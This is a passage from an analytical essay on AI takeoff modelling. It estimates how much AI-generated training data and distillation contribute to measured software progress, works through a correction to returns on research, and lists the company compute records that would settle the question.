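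None of these studies measures bε directly, which would take at least two rounds of the loop. A researcher would generate data with an older and a newer model of the same size, giving each equal chip time, then train identical students on the two datasets and work out how much extra pretraining would have produced the same difference between the students. The experiments so far support only rough values for each parameter.

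| Evidence | Parameter | Implied value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, solutions per attempt | ε for a better model of the same size | 0.1 to 0.4 | Counts solutions to a fixed set of problems |
| Bansal and colleagues, solutions per operation | ε for a larger model | −0.7 to −0.3 | Counts solutions to a fixed set of problems |
| Khatri and colleagues, if Scout had ten times the effective compute | ε | about 0.8 | Includes any lead from pretraining |
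| Shen and colleagues, best split of compute | b | 0.25 to 0.39 | Small models that only play chess |
| Ord, gains from reinforcement learning in o1 | b | about 0.3 | A few points read from a chart |

For tasks with reliable checks that take little compute, multiplying the first estimate of ε by the estimates of b gives bε between about 0.03 and 0.16. Using the higher ε from Khatri and colleagues raises this to about 0.3. I think 0.3 is a generous upper value, though a developer that keeps finding suitable harder problems might exceed it. If better models must also be larger, bε could be zero or negative.

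For tasks where the model has to judge its own work, progress stopped within a few rounds, so a long-run value near zero fits the evidence best. The value for AI research as a whole would lie between this and the value for tasks with a reliable check, depending on how much of the research can be reliably checked.

With bε at 0.1, the data loop makes progress accelerate only if r is already above 0.9. With bε at 0.3, an r above 0.7 is enough. None of these values is close to the bε of 1 that explosive growth from data alone would require.

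## How would the term be fitted to past progress without counting it twice?

Modellers estimate the returns to research (r) by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research inputs. If generated data produced part of that efficiency growth, r already includes some of the effect that the new term, bε, is supposed to add. A modeller who then adds bε to r counts the same data twice. Avoiding this requires knowing how much generation compute (G) developers have used and how much of the measured progress came from it, and nobody has measured either well.

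### How much compute goes into generating data?

The best public figures give little more than an upper limit on spending on generated data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final training runs took 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024. They took 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong. The remaining 77% to 90% paid for experiments, unreleased models and generated data, but the figures don't show how much went to each.

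These percentages are rough. To convert operations into dollars, Denain and Wu had to assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour and guess how efficiently each company used its chips. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6% to 24%.

Some of the compute used to generate a company's training data doesn't appear in that company's accounts. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude in a distillation campaign. Claude wrote that text, so the compute used to generate it isn't part of MiniMax's research compute.

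The guess that data generation takes about 20% of an AI company's compute goes back at least to the *Compute Forecast* in AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. The forecasters call their breakdown "a best guess not an informed forecast". The breakdown covers all of OpenAI's compute in 2024, including the third that served customers. Data generation would be 31% of the compute that remains after excluding customer use and safety monitoring. The forecasters imagined GPT-4o producing 500 trillion tokens, of which OpenAI kept about one in 16, and a larger model adding 5 trillion.

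The same breakdown gives 40% of compute to training runs and only 4% to experiments. That is hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's finding that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, unless most of the 40% went into runs that never led to a release. The 20% figure could still be about right, but the spending data don't support it.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* gives measured totals for Olmo 3, an open model family. By those totals, generating synthetic data took 37% of the project's GPU-hours but only about 17% of its energy, because the chips that generated the data drew a third as much power as the ones used for training. Neither figure includes the traces that the models wrote during reinforcement learning, a stage that used another 1.4 million GPU-hours. So even with complete records, the size of G depends on the unit and on what the modeller counts as generating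 data.

The same spending can also buy different numbers of operations, because chips run at different fractions of their peak speed. Suppose a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second costs $2 an hour, and a developer spends $100 million on a final training run and $200 million on generating data.

- The training run gets 50 million chip-hours. At 30% of peak speed, that is 5.4 × 10^25 operations.
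- Data generation gets 100 million chip-hours. At 7% of peak, the rough estimate for DeepSeek's data generation, that is 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

Generation costs twice as much as training but performs fewer than half as many operations. Experiments also use chips inefficiently, because researchers wait between runs, fix bugs and restart failed jobs. A modeller can measure compute in operations or by its cost in dollars or chip time, but has to use the same unit throughout. Dollars or chip time work better here because the estimates of r also rest on spending and staff numbers.

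The growth of G matters even more than its size, because only growth in G can explain growth in measured efficiency. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If data generation's share of that budget stayed constant, spending on it would also roughly triple.

### Why does generated data look like better software?

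If a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the recorded training compute, researchers report a tenfold gain in software efficiency, whatever made it possible.

Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year would mean a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain came from better data, including synthetic text and distillation. It doesn't think data explains everything, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

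Distillation can produce a large apparent gain in training efficiency because records of training compute usually leave out the teacher model's share. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of its larger teacher, BERT, and was trained with 3% of the compute. The apparent gain is more than thirtyfold, but a developer starting from scratch would have had to train both models.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) asks whether a small model's training compute should include that of the larger model that wrote its data. The answer can greatly change the result. In the earlier example, the teacher was trained with 10^26 operations, and the student was trained with 10^25 but performs like a model trained with 6 × 10^25. These figures ignore the compute used to run the teacher.

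| Share of the teacher's compute charged to the student | Student's total compute | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10^25 | 6 times |
| One-tenth | 2 × 10^25 | 3 times |
| All | 1.1 × 10^26 | 0.55 times |

The first row is reasonable if the developer needed the teacher anyway, for example to sell access to it. The last row is reasonable if the developer used the teacher only to generate data. A takeoff model can avoid choosing a row by comparing a company's best model with all the compute the company used to produce it, including the compute for every teacher. That comparison shows how far the frontier moves with a given stock of chips, which is what a takeoff model is meant to predict.

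Reasoning models cause a similar problem. In an illustration from Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-5, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million gives equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, a ninefold saving. Spending on later training hasn't changed, so this first gain is due to research.

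Developers then scaled up the training that follows pretraining. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for this stage could grow tenfold every four months, though Epoch didn't expect that pace to last much longer than a year. Most of this compute is used to generate attempts at problems. Because companies publish so little about this stage, existing estimates of software progress mostly rely on pretraining compute. If a model improves because its developer used a hundred times more compute after pretraining, an estimate based on pretraining compute counts the improvement as software progress.

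### How much of past progress came from data?

In 2026, researchers published an experiment that separated the effects of training data and model design. They collected open model recipes (architecture and training settings) and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using 10^17 to 10^19 operations each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, switching from 2019 to 2025 data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, while switching recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

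Multiplying the separate gains from data and recipes gives 44-fold, but the researchers measured a joint improvement of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. On a log scale, data therefore accounts for between half and nine-tenths of the joint gain, depending on whether the overlap is credited to recipes or to data.

The experiment tested curated web text and no generated data, so its result doesn't give the share a modeller should subtract from r. The 2019 collection held pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from a much larger scrape of the web, filtered by a classifier trained to recognise text that improves a model. The researchers say they didn't investigate whether synthetic data can usefully expand a collection.

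A takeoff model should count a better filter as research, because somebody has to invent it, it takes relatively little compute to run, and doubling the chips that run it doesn't produce twice as much good text. A filter also selects from a finite supply of web pages, while the data-stock equations assume that developers can keep adding to D. The gains might be smaller at the frontier, because a large model has room to learn from mediocre text that would waste a small model's capacity.

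Human-made data is another part of the record that doesn't belong in D. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, passed $1 billion in revenue. Developers buy this data, so it fits better in the revenue loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. To fit the new term, a modeller needs the share of progress that came from generated data alone, but no published experiment has measured it.

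There is one indirect sign that the share has risen. In early 2026, Epoch AI observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the most likely explanation. Much of that data probably came from reinforcement learning and other ways of generating data, which were growing quickly at the time.

### Gains that appear only in larger training runs

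Some measured progress comes from neither new ideas nor new data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed or replaced individual innovations in small models, such as the optimiser or the way a model represents word positions, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

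They found a much larger effect when they varied the size of the training run, because the transformer's lead over the older LSTM design grows with scale. Extending the trend to 2023 levels of compute gives a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers. Better rules for balancing model size against training text, which also matter more at larger scales, give a further 3.7-fold gain.

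Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms. The exact number is uncertain because they extrapolated from small experiments across several orders of magnitude of compute. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in slope between the two designs is 25% larger or smaller.

The reconstruction is 6.5 times smaller than the original 22,000-fold estimate, and the researchers suggest data selection as one of several explanations. If data explained the whole gap, it would account for about 19% of progress up to 2023, far less than in the web-text experiment. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Gundlach and colleagues tested no datasets and measured how well models predict text, while the web-text experiment used benchmark scores, which rise when training text resembles the questions.

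An extreme case from the appendix of Cunningham and colleagues shows how scale can be mistaken for research. In the notation used here, suppose that

A = min(S, C) × C

so that better software helps only up to a limit set by training compute. If S is already larger than C, then A = C². A researcher who calculates software efficiency as A/C gets C. Ten times more compute then looks like a tenfold improvement in software, even if nobody has had a new idea.

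Subtracting the whole 88% from r would remove too much, since researchers had to invent the transformer. A developer that already had 2023's compute in 2017 could have gotten most of the gain immediately. But estimates of r from past data count the growth in that gain from larger training runs as research progress, so they are too high for a software intelligence explosion.

The choice of baseline also affects the result. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with the same efficient design. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays constant at twofold when compared with an ordinary transformer. An estimate of the gain from generated data would need an equally clear baseline, such as a model trained with the same recipe and at the same scale on human-written text only.

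### A worked correction

When software progress is steady, Cunningham and colleagues show, the return to research is a ratio of two growth rates:

return to research = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

This ratio equals r if, after full automation, research inputs grow in proportion to effective compute. Suppose past data give r = 1.2, but a third of the measured progress came from data that developers generated with a growing amount of compute. Research then accounts for two-thirds of the numerator, so the research part of r is 0.8.

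The experiments on checkable tasks give a generous upper value of 0.3 for bε, the data loop's contribution. Without the correction, r + bε is 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, well above the threshold of 1. With the correction, it is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, only just above the threshold.

In this example, a model with no data term would have given 1.2, which is too high by 0.1. Adding the term without the correction makes the result too high by 0.4. The model with no data term comes fairly close because its r already includes the past contribution of generated data, as in the AI Futures Model, where data improves in step with algorithms. Its result is still too high because that contribution partly depended on adding chips, which stops once the number of chips is fixed.

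| Share of past progress from generated data | Research part of r | Sum if bε = 0.1 | Sum if bε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| One-sixth | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| One-third | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| One-half | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

With bε at 0.3, the sum drops below 1 once the share exceeds 42%. With bε at 0.1, a share of 25% is enough.

The example makes several assumptions:

- Progress was steady over the period, so the ratio of growth rates measures the return to research.
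- The share refers to logarithmic growth. If efficiency rose eightfold, a third of the progress is a factor of two.
- The number of chips is fixed after research becomes automated, so G stops growing.
- Data generation was not among the research inputs, or it grew as fast as the others.
- None of the measured progress came from larger training runs.

The last two are probably wrong. The denominator may well include data generation, because company accounts count it as research compute. Suppose data generation took 15% of research spending and grew tenfold a year, while everything else tripled. Removing it from the inputs as well as from the measured progress would then raise the research part from 0.8 to 0.93. Accounting for larger training runs would lower the research part. If they produced another third of the measured progress, it would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and the sum would be only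 0.7 even with bε = 0.3.

### Do the assumed numbers fit together?

The share of past progress that came from generated data, the data return (b) and the yield response (ε) must all fit the same history, so a modeller can't choose them independently. Suppose research inputs tripled every year and r is 1.2. Measured software efficiency then rose 3.7-fold a year. If a third of this growth, in log terms, came from generated data, data contributed a factor of 1.55 a year and research a factor of 2.4.

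With b = 0.3, the data stock had to grow 4.3-fold a year to contribute that much. If G tripled each year, the extra chips account for a factor of three. Better models have to account for only the remaining factor of 1.44. Software efficiency rose 3.7-fold over the same year, so

ε = log 1.44 / log 3.7 = 0.28

which makes bε about 0.08. The corrected sum is then 0.88, below the threshold.

Reaching 1.1, as in the worked correction, would require better models to increase the yield of data more than three times as strongly in the future as they did in this imagined past. That could happen, for instance if AI systems learned to design good training tasks, but the modeller would have to argue for it. ε could also have been 1 all along if G had grown by only 16% a year, but such slow growth is hard to believe given how fast companies have been adding chips.

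This check assumes that the data stock grew as fast as the flow of new data, which may not be true of a practice that became widespread only a few years ago. It also leaves out growth in training compute. If larger training runs helped models produce more data per chip, ε would be even lower than 0.28.

Uncertainty about the overall rate of progress is larger than any of these corrections. If research inputs tripled each year, Epoch AI's interval of twofold to fiftyfold progress a year gives an r from 0.6 to 3.6. Its best guess of tenfold gives 2.1, and the threefold rate that Cunningham and colleagues use gives 1.

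A modeller who raises the rate of progress should also reconsider what caused it. Epoch AI points out that some influential estimates of r used the threefold rate and would rise with a faster one. But if generated data explained the whole difference between threefold and tenfold progress, it would account for 52% of total progress, and subtracting that share would bring r back from 2.1 to 1.

### Which records would settle the split?

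Outsiders can't separate these effects using the accounts that companies now publish. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* shows research compute as a single category for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing listed that amount for the first half of 2026. That total doesn't show how much went into generating data. Cunningham and colleagues looked for figures on how much AI companies spend on inference for research and found none.

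AI companies could publish or share most of what a modeller needs without revealing their methods:

- **Generation compute by year.** The figures should give chip-hours and dollars, list experiments separately, and show how much of the generation took place during reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 developers have shown that a detailed record is feasible.
- **The teachers.** For each dataset, a company would state the training compute of the models that wrote it and whether those models had other uses.
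- **Compute used after pretraining.** Without it, a bigger budget for reinforcement learning looks like better software.
- **Growth in other research inputs.** Cunningham and colleagues ask for staff numbers by type of job, spending on experiments and total research spending, with a price index to adjust for cheaper chips.

These records would show how fast G has grown, but not how much the generated data improved the models. To measure that, a developer would have to train models using the same recipe and the same amount of compute, with and without the generated data. Doing this at two or more scales would show whether the benefit of the data depends on the size of the training run. Training models on a few intermediate amounts of generated data would also give an estimate of b.

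A second experiment could separate new ideas about data from the compute used to carry them out. The developer would run last year's method for generating data on this year's chips with this year's model, then train a new model on the result. It would then repeat the process with this year's method. Any extra gain from the newer method belongs to research, and the rest belongs to the data term.

Surveys would take much less compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would make progress with twice as many researchers, twice the compute, or both. A company could add a question about doubling only the chips that generate data. The answers would be subjective, but the managers who divide up the chips already make this judgement and can see how well their past choices worked.
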